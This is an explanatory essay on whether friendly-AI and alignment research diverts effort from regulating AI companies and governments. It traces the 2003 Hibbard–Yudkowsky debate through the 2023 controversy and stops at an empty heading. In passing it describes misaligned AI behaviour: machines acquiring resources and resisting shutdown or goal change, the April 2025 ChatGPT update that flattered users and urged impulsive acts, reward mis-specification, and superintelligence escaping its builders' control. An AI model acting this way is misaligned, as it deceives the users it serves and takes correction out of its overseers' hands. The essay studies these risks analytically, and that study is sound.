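# Does work on friendly AI divert attention from regulating powerful institutions?

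## What is friendly AI, and what is the complaint against it?

Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, introduced the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and research on the problem grew into the field now called AI alignment. Critics, beginning with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2003, have objected that this research draws effort away from making and enforcing rules for the companies and governments that build and use AI. Defenders reply that each kind of work depends on the other.

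### Friendly AI and alignment

Yudkowsky defined friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on ability and includes systems far more capable than humans, so he ruled out any safety method that works only because the machine is not very clever or believes something false. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. Safety then depends on the machine's own goals. The contents list of his chapter on policy puts a minus sign beside regulation and a plus sign beside "selective support", so he was aware from the beginning of the choice between designing good machines and regulating their makers.

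The machine he had in mind is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasons for fearing one. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal, since each helps it achieve the goal. If the machine can improve itself quickly, its makers may discover a mistake in its goal only when they can no longer correct it.

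Value alignment is the research problem of making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend it to have. It applies to chatbots as much as to superintelligences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, adds that these intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Researchers disagree about what alignment is for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three ideals (preventing an AI takeover, preventing social harm, and getting AI to do its task well) and argues that they lead to conflicting priorities for technical work.

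A small alignment failure reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update on April 25 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This was an example of the Midas problem in a product update, because OpenAI wanted a helpful model but partly rewarded one that got users' approving clicks.

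### Governance and regulation

Governance means the laws, agencies, courts, standards and agreements that constrain those who build and use AI. Regulation is the legally binding part, and for the most advanced systems it is still the smaller part. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. They describe most risk management as voluntary, but say a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

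Binding rules can fail too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen applicants or decide promotions to post bias audits of that software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. They reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations where the city agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Job applicants often did not know that AI had screened them, according to a copy of the Comptroller's newsletter posted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

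These two failures differ in who had a reason to fix them. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to behave as it did, and it withdrew the update. A biased hiring tool might do what the employer bought it to do, and rejected applicants, who may not know the tool exists, depend on an agency to investigate. Critics of friendly AI are mostly concerned with problems like the one in New York. They speak of present harms, meaning damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, harm to children and job loss. Alignment researchers more often cite catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, of which existential risk is the extreme case.

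### Five claims inside one complaint

The diversion claim is that alignment work, or talk of catastrophic risk, takes attention, money or political effort away from regulating powerful institutions, meaning the large companies and government bodies that own, fund or deploy AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a version of this claim in terms of finite talent, funding and attention. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives a more political version, in which money and influence from the AI safety movement have shifted political focus, in the United States and abroad, from present harms to threats of extinction. Statements like these combine at least five claims.

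1. People who hear about AI catastrophe worry less about present harms.
2. Money and talent go to alignment that would otherwise have gone to regulation.
3. Lawmakers drop present harms from their agenda.
4. Companies use talk of future danger to avoid rules.
5. The alignment framing turns a political question, whose interests AI serves, into an engineering one.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, a company might warn of extinction to escape a privacy law but fail because voters and legislators still care about privacy.

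The claim about public worry is the easiest to test. A researcher can randomly assign people to read about AI catastrophe or something else, then ask both groups how much they worry about bias or job loss. Opinion polls over time are weaker evidence because much else changes between polls. But even a clean experiment measures only individuals' attitudes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

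It is harder to establish whether alignment research diverts money and talent from work on regulating powerful institutions. Grant records and career histories show where funds and people went, but not where they would have gone if alignment research had not existed. Evidence of that could come from something like donors' stated second choices, or a funder that switched from one field to the other.

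Counts of published papers don't show whether safety research has drawn effort away from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research made up only 0.5% of those accepted in 2020. By 2025 its share had reached 6.4%, which was larger than the share for ethics. Over the same years, ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Ethics might have grown faster without safety research, or the new safety researchers might otherwise have worked on making models more capable. The counts are also a poor measure of work on regulation, since only 183 of the 4,226 ethics papers had governance or law as their main subject. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either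 safety or ethics, which is good evidence that the two communities are separate but weak evidence that one took the other's recruits.

For lawmakers, the relevant records are bills, hearings and enacted laws, sorted by subject and compared over time. To show that lawmakers' attention was diverted, a rise in bills about catastrophe must have caused proposals on present harms to shrink, stall or be traded away in negotiations.

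Whether companies talk about future danger in order to avoid regulation is a separate question from whether the talk has that effect. Evidence about intent comes from comparing what executives say in public with their companies' lobbying disclosures, internal documents and positions on particular bills. Showing an effect would require finding a rule that legislators weakened or abandoned because of the talk.

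The claim about framing is partly conceptual, so no survey will settle it, but one can check whether alignment researchers address the political question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 91% did not identify whose values the AI should follow. These percentages are rough, because the sample grew out of four much-cited papers and the readers agreed with one another only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 80% on whether it identified whose values to follow. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the conceptual case that the proper question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", and that this is a question of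 governance. Neither work shows that legislators or courts stopped asking that question because engineers left it out.

### Research is one thing, talk of catastrophe another

Alignment research, which consists of experiments, mathematics and software, is distinct from talk of catastrophe in open letters, interviews, speeches and testimony. Hibbard's objection in 2003 was mainly to a research programme, but most of the evidence now cited for or against diversion concerns the talk. A finding about one does not carry over to the other. A newspaper reader's fear of superintelligence does not itself take grant money from other work, and a laboratory can spend heavily on alignment without its executives ever mentioning extinction.

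The gap between the two is wide in published work. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The 1.3% figure probably understates how many of the researchers have catastrophe in mind, because a language model gave each paper a single main topic based on its title and abstract. An interpretability paper by someone who fears an AI takeover therefore counts as interpretability. Even so, most of the daily work is on the behaviour and workings of models rather than on catastrophe itself.

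Much of that work also has uses today. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, list interpretability and training on human preferences among the ways to reduce harm from current systems. They argue that "AI safety" ought to mean any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but concede that many people in the field do not use the term that way. If their definition were adopted, AI safety would include some of the research that critics want to protect from it. The label affects who gets funding and which experts governments invite to advise them.

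### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues state the complaint most explicitly and call it the Distraction Argument. Their version is about public talk of existential risk, and it goes as follows.

- **Premise 1.** Discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment in AI; (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
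- **Premise 2.** If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
- **Conclusion.** The discourse distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Each of the four parts of Premise 1 is an empirical claim about cause, so Swoboda and colleagues ask of each whether the pattern exists, whether the discourse caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment shows why the second question matters. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also rising, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both.

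Premise 2 is also mostly empirical, though it looks like a point of logic. It holds only if attention to one danger takes attention away from another, which depends on how voters, editors and legislatures behave. It also raises a conceptual question about how much attention must be displaced before "distraction" is the right word. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs and judge the argument largely unsupported, though they rely a good deal on single examples from 2023 and 2024.

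The argument in this form is purely descriptive. To conclude that anyone should talk less about extinction or leave alignment research, one needs a further premise about which harms deserve the effort more, and that premise can't come from data. The argument also omits the claim about money and talent and the claim about framing, the two that bear most directly on alignment research. The investment in part (a) is investment in AI itself.

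Three terms from economics help with those omitted claims. The opportunity cost of a year spent on alignment is the value of the best other use of that year. Two activities are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Interpretability research would complement the New York hiring law if inspectors could use its tools to find out why a program rejects people. It would be a substitute if officials accepted a company's alignment work in place of an inspection. Smart and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives, relying on the company's claim that its training method is value-aligned, though nobody had independently evaluated the method.

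## How did the argument begin, and why did it return in 2023?

The argument began in May 2003 on SL4 and AGI, two mailing lists for people interested in machines that might exceed human intelligence. Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted a critique of the friendly AI guidelines published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small nonprofit that employed Yudkowsky. Both men expected superintelligence and thought that a badly designed one could destroy humanity, but they disagreed about whether politics could do anything about that risk.

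### Why Yudkowsky expected regulation to fail

Hibbard was answering a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that Congress, or any committee, would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible, and that the most plausible ideas about AI were wrong. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory design feature involved some "unbreakable" restraint, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. People who propose such restraints assume that a machine will naturally want to dominate people and that somebody must restrain it. Yudkowsky thought designers should build a machine that wants to be friendly, because they have already failed if it stops wanting to. He expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable".

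Yudkowsky's argument about enforcement applies even to a competent legislature. An inspector could verify that a self-replicating device encrypts its own blueprint, a rule that nanotechnology researchers had proposed. But it is hard to see how anyone would verify that programmers had avoided rationalizing when they told a young AI what is good. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, which is divided into parts that a programmer can change one at a time. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. Yudkowsky did not believe that any law could both guarantee a friendly AI and let a court check compliance objectively.

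That is a very high standard. Legislatures pass car safety rules because they reduce deaths, even though they do not prevent all of them. Yudkowsky had a reason to ask for more, since a single unfriendly superintelligence might end humanity. But his own alternative offered no guarantee either. He relied on the most advanced projects having the ablest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem of friendliness.

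In the same work, Yudkowsky named conditions under which that would fail. More computing power, he wrote, lowers the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, so with enough of it a mediocre team could build an AI that isn't friendly. His case against regulation also assumed that differences in researchers' intelligence would matter more than differences in funding. If funding came to matter more, safety would depend on how widely AI developers had learned and accepted a workable theory of friendliness.

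### Hibbard's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that researchers' good intentions would not determine the values of the most powerful AIs. Those AIs, he wrote, would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the five-thousand-dollar computers on researchers' desks. Corporations would give their AIs values that served profit, and governments would give theirs values that served political and military power. These organisations would use the researchers' public ideas, hire the researchers or buy their work, or a government would seize the work and forbid them to publish it, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

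Hibbard concluded that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these owners to build AIs that protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules he compared to those on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He most feared AIs that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

He also objected that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and left their meaning to the programmers or to the AI itself. He argued that a company could then choose whatever definitions suited it.

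Yudkowsky (2003), in a message headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger is people doing it by accident. He saw nothing to fight over, because anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented the whole species and leave it able to improve morally as people do. He thought it was easy to find a fair procedure but very hard to find a design that worked. Someone who tried to build an AI devoted to a company's profits, he argued, would not understand it well enough to control it and would destroy everybody, including the company. He added that it was hopeless to enforce friendliness on a developer who opposed it.

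Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and the same class of AI.
3. No AI rapidly improves itself, and there is no "first" AI. AIs enter existing society a little at a time, and everyone's improve at about the same rate.
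4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand.
5. Government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand some design choices that matter to society. Society's interests conflict with the developers' over those choices, and the conflict matters more than differences in the developers' competence.

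Hibbard replied on May 11, 2003, denying that he had ever called safe AI easy or AI goals short-term. He accepted that power depends on algorithms as well as hardware, but said that nobody had managed to keep important algorithms secret for long, least of all from powerful organisations. On the competence of officials, he pointed to nuclear energy, where the public expects government workers to judge whether a design is safe. He gave two examples of conflicts of interest: an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

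Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed mainly about the sixth assumption. Suppose a typical developer has a 1% chance of making a superintelligence do what the developer intends. Then the developer's intentions can affect at most 1% of outcomes, and almost all effort should go into raising that chance. If the chance is already 80%, it matters a great deal whose intentions they are. Yudkowsky assumed something like the first case and Hibbard something like the second, and neither offered evidence for the number. Yudkowsky conceded that he might regard the matter as ordinary politics if officials could understand the relevant choices and the public disputed the outcomes, but that was not the kind of AI he was worried about.

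### A challenge to name one regulation

On May 26, 2003, Yudkowsky challenged proponents of AI regulation to "[n]ame one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would also improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had managed it so far. Hibbard took up the challenge on May 29, but warned that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his idea.

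Hibbard's draft rule covered any artifact that learns, meaning its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the signal from which it learns what to pursue. A separate algorithm, trained by experts in human behaviour, would supply this signal by recognising happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup>, which would exclude most harmless programs but still cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Harmless learning programs above the limit could get exemptions case by case.

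He sketched two ways to enforce it. The strict version would forbid all such machines outside a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Manufacturers would equip every powerful chip with a device that shut the chip down if it was working in a large cluster and the owner had no inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers, since nobody could build an AI without many people knowing something about it. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the looser version, the government would also license private projects, place inspectors in their design teams, and make the designers prove that they complied.

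Yudkowsky, as quoted in Hibbard's reply of May 30, 2003, objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness signal with a euphoric drug or with quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins. The design would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins, and then it would be too late. Hibbard answered that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand that happiness means family, freedom, food and meaningful work. He added that the same objection could apply to any concrete definition of good values, and that the institute's response, to leave values undefined, gave a loophole to anyone who wanted to evade the rules.

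Yudkowsky had the stronger technical argument in this exchange. Understanding what people mean by happiness does not make a machine pursue it if its training rewarded something else. The flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 was a mild example. But his objection applies to only half of the draft. The other half (a computing threshold, licences, inspectors, chip controls and a treaty) could work with a different safety standard, or with a plain order to stop. Hibbard revised the happiness proposal in 2004, adding a step in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness.

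A law that used Hibbard's figure would now apply to single chips. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the reduced precision that developers use for training. Hibbard had cited a prediction that the chip technology of the time would reach its limit at about 10<sup>12</sup>. Legislators still returned to the general idea. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing threshold, though it counts the total operations used in training rather than operations per second.

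The argument about competence soon became an argument about democracy. On May 29, 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that democracy confers "faith and the illusion of infallibility", and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and replied that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a note added to his critique, Hibbard compared the institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

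### Would AI improve suddenly or gradually?

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the lists, thought much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. In a hard takeoff, a radical insight lets one AI system improve itself so fast that nothing else can keep up. In a soft takeoff, AI approaches and passes human ability in stages, which leaves time for peer review and government rules. Goertzel did not call either side wrong, because he thought the institute's work suited a hard takeoff and Hibbard's suited a soft one. He expected something in between, and that did not reassure him.

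In his message of May 26, 2003, Hibbard largely accepted this diagnosis. He expected a very rapid rise in intelligence eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, because a machine would need long experience to make fine judgements of value. The first intelligent machines might themselves be decades away. If the rise came too quickly for the public to react, he wrote, regulation would be too late and there would be no need to worry about it.

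Given time to react, he saw three policies:

- **Prohibit AI**, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000. Hibbard thought this technically impossible, since outlaws would build it anyway, and politically unlikely, since people would want the benefits.
- **Allow AI without regulation**, which he took to be the position of the institute and of most people on SL4. He thought frightened voters would never accept it, and he put the probability that it would lead to unsafe AI close to 1.
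- **Allow AI and regulate it**, the best of a bad set.

He considered the objection that rules would slow law-abiding projects and let an unsafe one win. He replied that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers, staff and network connections, and that the government could outspend it. He admitted that he had no good answer for countries that declined to regulate, beyond the hope that democracies would be richer, cooperate and develop the technology first.

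The speed of takeoff settles only part of the disagreement between the two men. Officials could have time during a slow takeoff and still be unable to judge a design, and a government could act before a fast one began. Hibbard advised waiting, writing that regulation would be counterproductive while researchers had nothing close to real intelligence. This made his plan more vulnerable to a fast takeoff than it had to be. If the first sign of real intelligence came shortly before the takeoff, his public movement would have had almost no time to form.

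### The dispute from 2005 to 2012

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a new goal for friendly AI, which he called collective volition. A very powerful machine would predict what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and would act on that prediction. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) was glad that the theory dropped the undefined terms but said that it still "discounts pre-singularity politics". As Hibbard read it, Yudkowsky advised people not to fight over the design of AI, because well-meaning and ill-meaning designers were equally likely to fail. The theory included no advice on what to do instead, so Hibbard presumed that Yudkowsky's institute wanted people's money and time.

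This is close to the modern diversion claim, in which support for alignment replaces political action. Hibbard inferred it from the institute's documents and did not name anyone who had given up politics to become a donor.

He doubted that the money would achieve much, because the institute would have to build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Department of Defense and the Japanese government did. Even if it did, he expected the United States government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison, as he said it had threatened George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. If the machine failed to find a collective volition and shut itself down, as the theory allowed, someone else could still build a different one.

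The following spring Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that a conference on superintelligence had no speaker who would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about both the dangers of AI and "his contempt for any regulation". Other people worried about advanced AI also opposed regulating it. LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, has a summary of the debate called *Regulation and AI Risk*. The summary cites McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that governments should fund safe AI projects and leave development unregulated, partly because rules would have to be global to work. It also cites Kaushal and Nolan, who warned in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them, and who also preferred public funding.

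By 2012 the tone had softened. Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director of the Singularity Institute, exchanged public letters with Hibbard from April to July of that year. Hibbard was now working on alignment himself, publishing mathematical papers on how to give an AI safe goals, but he ranked the political problem above the technical one. He worried less about an AI that killed everyone because it had failed to learn human values than about one that correctly learned what its rich and powerful masters wanted and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

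He compared the problem to finance. People largely know how to keep an economy stable, by limiting debt and forbidding firms to hide it. The hard part is imposing the limits. Similarly, once somebody knew how to build safe AI, it would take politics to make every developer do it, and even more politics to slow AI development worldwide, as the institute wanted.

Muehlhauser was not sure which problem was harder. He granted that an AI serving a narrow group was a serious worry, but he was just as worried about well-meaning people who underestimated unintended consequences. He wrote that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and maximize them was like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. A machine might learn what people value and have no motive to act on it. Hibbard replied that any reasonable set of human values would rule out extinction,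 but this assumed that the machine already had such values. On politics, Muehlhauser was doubtful about the public. His two other ideas were to persuade a few key researchers to change their work and to have governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although he feared that the second could start an arms race.

Hibbard thought that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements gave grounds for hope. He suggested that a movement on AI could grow out of issues people already cared about, such as privacy and workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. He was proposing to use concern about present harms to build support for controlling future AI. Later critics more often treated present harms and future AI as competing concerns.

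### Crawford and Calo's "blind spot"

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social and legal effects of technology, put the complaint in a new form in the journal *Nature* in October 2016. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on the future of AI. Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that the workshops had shown that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers already used AI systems, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing the sustained effects on the people concerned. Meanwhile, hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, above all a machine that would rule or destroy humanity.

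They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which had found that software judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to flag black defendants by mistake as white ones. They also cited a Chicago algorithm that picked out people likely to be involved in a shooting. It made the police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime. In another of their examples, a program for predicting complications of pneumonia recommended sending asthma patients home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care.

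Crawford and Calo identified three existing responses to the social effects of AI. Companies complied with legal duties and industry practice, designers consulted likely users about their values, and commentators ran thought experiments about killer machines and self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo considered these responses valuable but insufficient, even together. Designers' methods, for instance, usually assume that the system will be built, and help less with deciding whether it should be. Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, and would draw on philosophy, law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines.

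The article is good evidence that harms were occurring and that few people were measuring them, but it is weak evidence of diversion because it does not show that anyone who worried about superintelligence would otherwise have studied Chicago's police. It also changed the terms of the dispute. Hibbard believed in superintelligence and wanted laws to control it, while Crawford and Calo thought the prospect was hindering work on systems already in use. They asked funders mainly for more research, including research on regulation.

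### The revival of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited the risks of propaganda, extreme automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

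An article in the British magazine Prospect objected that the letter dealt mainly with distant threats and named only one near-term concern, political disinformation. The article pointed out that AI was already harming people of colour, welfare recipients and homeless people, and that more than 20 American cities and states had restricted police use of facial recognition without first needing a theory of superintelligence. But besides a pause, the letter called for new regulatory authorities for AI, auditing, and liability for harm that AI causes, so it is hard to describe as an attempt to avoid regulation. The stronger complaint is about which harms the rules would cover.

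In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned that AI could soon surpass people and learn to destroy them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is a former Google employee who had organised against the company's work for the Pentagon. In a Fast Company Middle East interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's alarm a distraction from the corporations that control AI. Hibbard had raised the same concern about ownership twenty years earlier. Whittaker also saw no evidence that models which run on surveillance data and a handful of companies' computers were conscious, and noted that people could still unplug the servers. Her argument about consciousness is weaker, because fear of superintelligence depends on what a machine can do and what it aims at, whether or not it feels anything.

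Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in the same month that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. They wrote that experts had been warning about those problems for years but had received much less attention.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, according to Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as Myers West and Kak pointed out in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*. The two lead the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and they complained that such discussions were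 far removed from how people actually use AI.

The executives' signatures explain much of why the old argument came back with such force. The 2003 warning came from a small nonprofit with no product to sell, but in 2023 it also came from people whose companies would be bound by new laws, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed soon after suggesting that the European rules might force the company to leave. This made it easy to suspect the executives' motives, though that suspicion is not evidence that the warning diverted attention from regulation. An article in Scientific American described the real threat as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and software that helps employers to underpay workers.

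Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for measuring racial and gender bias in facial recognition, stated the claim most exactly in October. In her essay *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, which AIPressRoom reposted, she wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She added that companies that feared their tools could end humanity could simply not release them. She objected to this ranking but did not oppose work against lethal AI, and suggested that governments begin by banning autonomous weapons. Someone can accept her objection and still want people to work on alignment.

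### Huw Price's reply to *Nature*

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The editors compared talk of existential risk to a magician's sleight of hand, and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation.

The philosopher Huw Price replied, first with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). *Big bang, low bar* applies the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers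 said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers in the programme put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offered this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that might threaten humanity.

Price therefore argued that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside must be extremely confident, and *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident when leading AI scientists disagreed with them. He anticipated the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a tiny chance of catastrophe. He answered that the probabilities people cite for AI are far from tiny.

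Price's rule is a sound test of when to dismiss a danger, but it doesn't determine how much attention the danger should get, or whether that takes attention away from rules on bias and surveillance. The second question was half of the editors' complaint, and Price responded only that time and money are finite, that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that studying them together would waste less effort. Brauner and Chan also argued for discussing both. These recommendations are reasonable, but they don't address the critics' claim about what people do in practice, which continued to circulate. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* repeats it in almost the same terms, saying that stories about superintelligence shift debate "from material power to imagined futures".

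### What became of the premises of 2003

Hibbard was right about ownership. A few large companies spend billions of dollars to own or rent the computers that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with ambitions similar to the Singularity Institute's. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft because it could not otherwise pay for computing. This is close to what Hibbard described, with public-spirited researchers ending up working for wealthy organisations. Whether the owners' interests would still decide what a well-aligned AI does is a separate question.

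Yudkowsky's reliance on talent has done badly by his own test. Funding and computing power turned out to matter a great deal, and developers built very capable systems without understanding in detail how those systems work. He had warned in 2003 that sheer computing power would make this possible. Progress so far also looks more like Hibbard's soft takeoff, with several companies releasing better models year after year and governments able to watch, although it could still become sudden later. Yudkowsky's doubt that an official could look at a design and tell whether it is safe still stands, because the developers cannot reliably do so either.

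Yudkowsky changed his mind about governments. In March 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that a six-month pause was too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a cap on computing power, and the tracking of chip sales. He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* and other critiques singled out this proposal. Much of the rest of his plan resembles the enforcement half of Hibbard's 2003 draft.

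His institute, which had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, followed in January 2024, when its leaders announced that they would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. They had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had already taken the case to the United States Senate. In a written statement, Bourgon warned against expecting AI progress to stop at the human level, but also described how image generators threatened his wife's graphic design business.

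MIRI's leaders still disagree with Hibbard about the danger. They expect a superintelligence to escape its builders' control, so they think the owner's intentions matter little. Hibbard also did not want a halt, because he thought prohibition was impossible. Yudkowsky agreed in 2001 that it was impossible, and asked anyone who believed the world could give up AI to show first that it could give up nuclear weapons.

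## Why might aligning a superintelligence appeal more than regulating an industry?

MIRI worked on the technical problem of alignment for two decades before it turned to policy, and many people who share its fears still choose research over politics. Some people attribute that choice to the researchers' temperament or their donors' interests. Others argue that one more researcher does more good than one more lobbyist.

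Direct evidence on motives is scarce. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about how they choose their methods. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts' beliefs about risk and the arguments that moved them. Neither survey covered why people had chosen alignment over law or politics. Most testimony about motives comes from insiders, several of whom work in advocacy and want more funding for it.

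### An attractive puzzle

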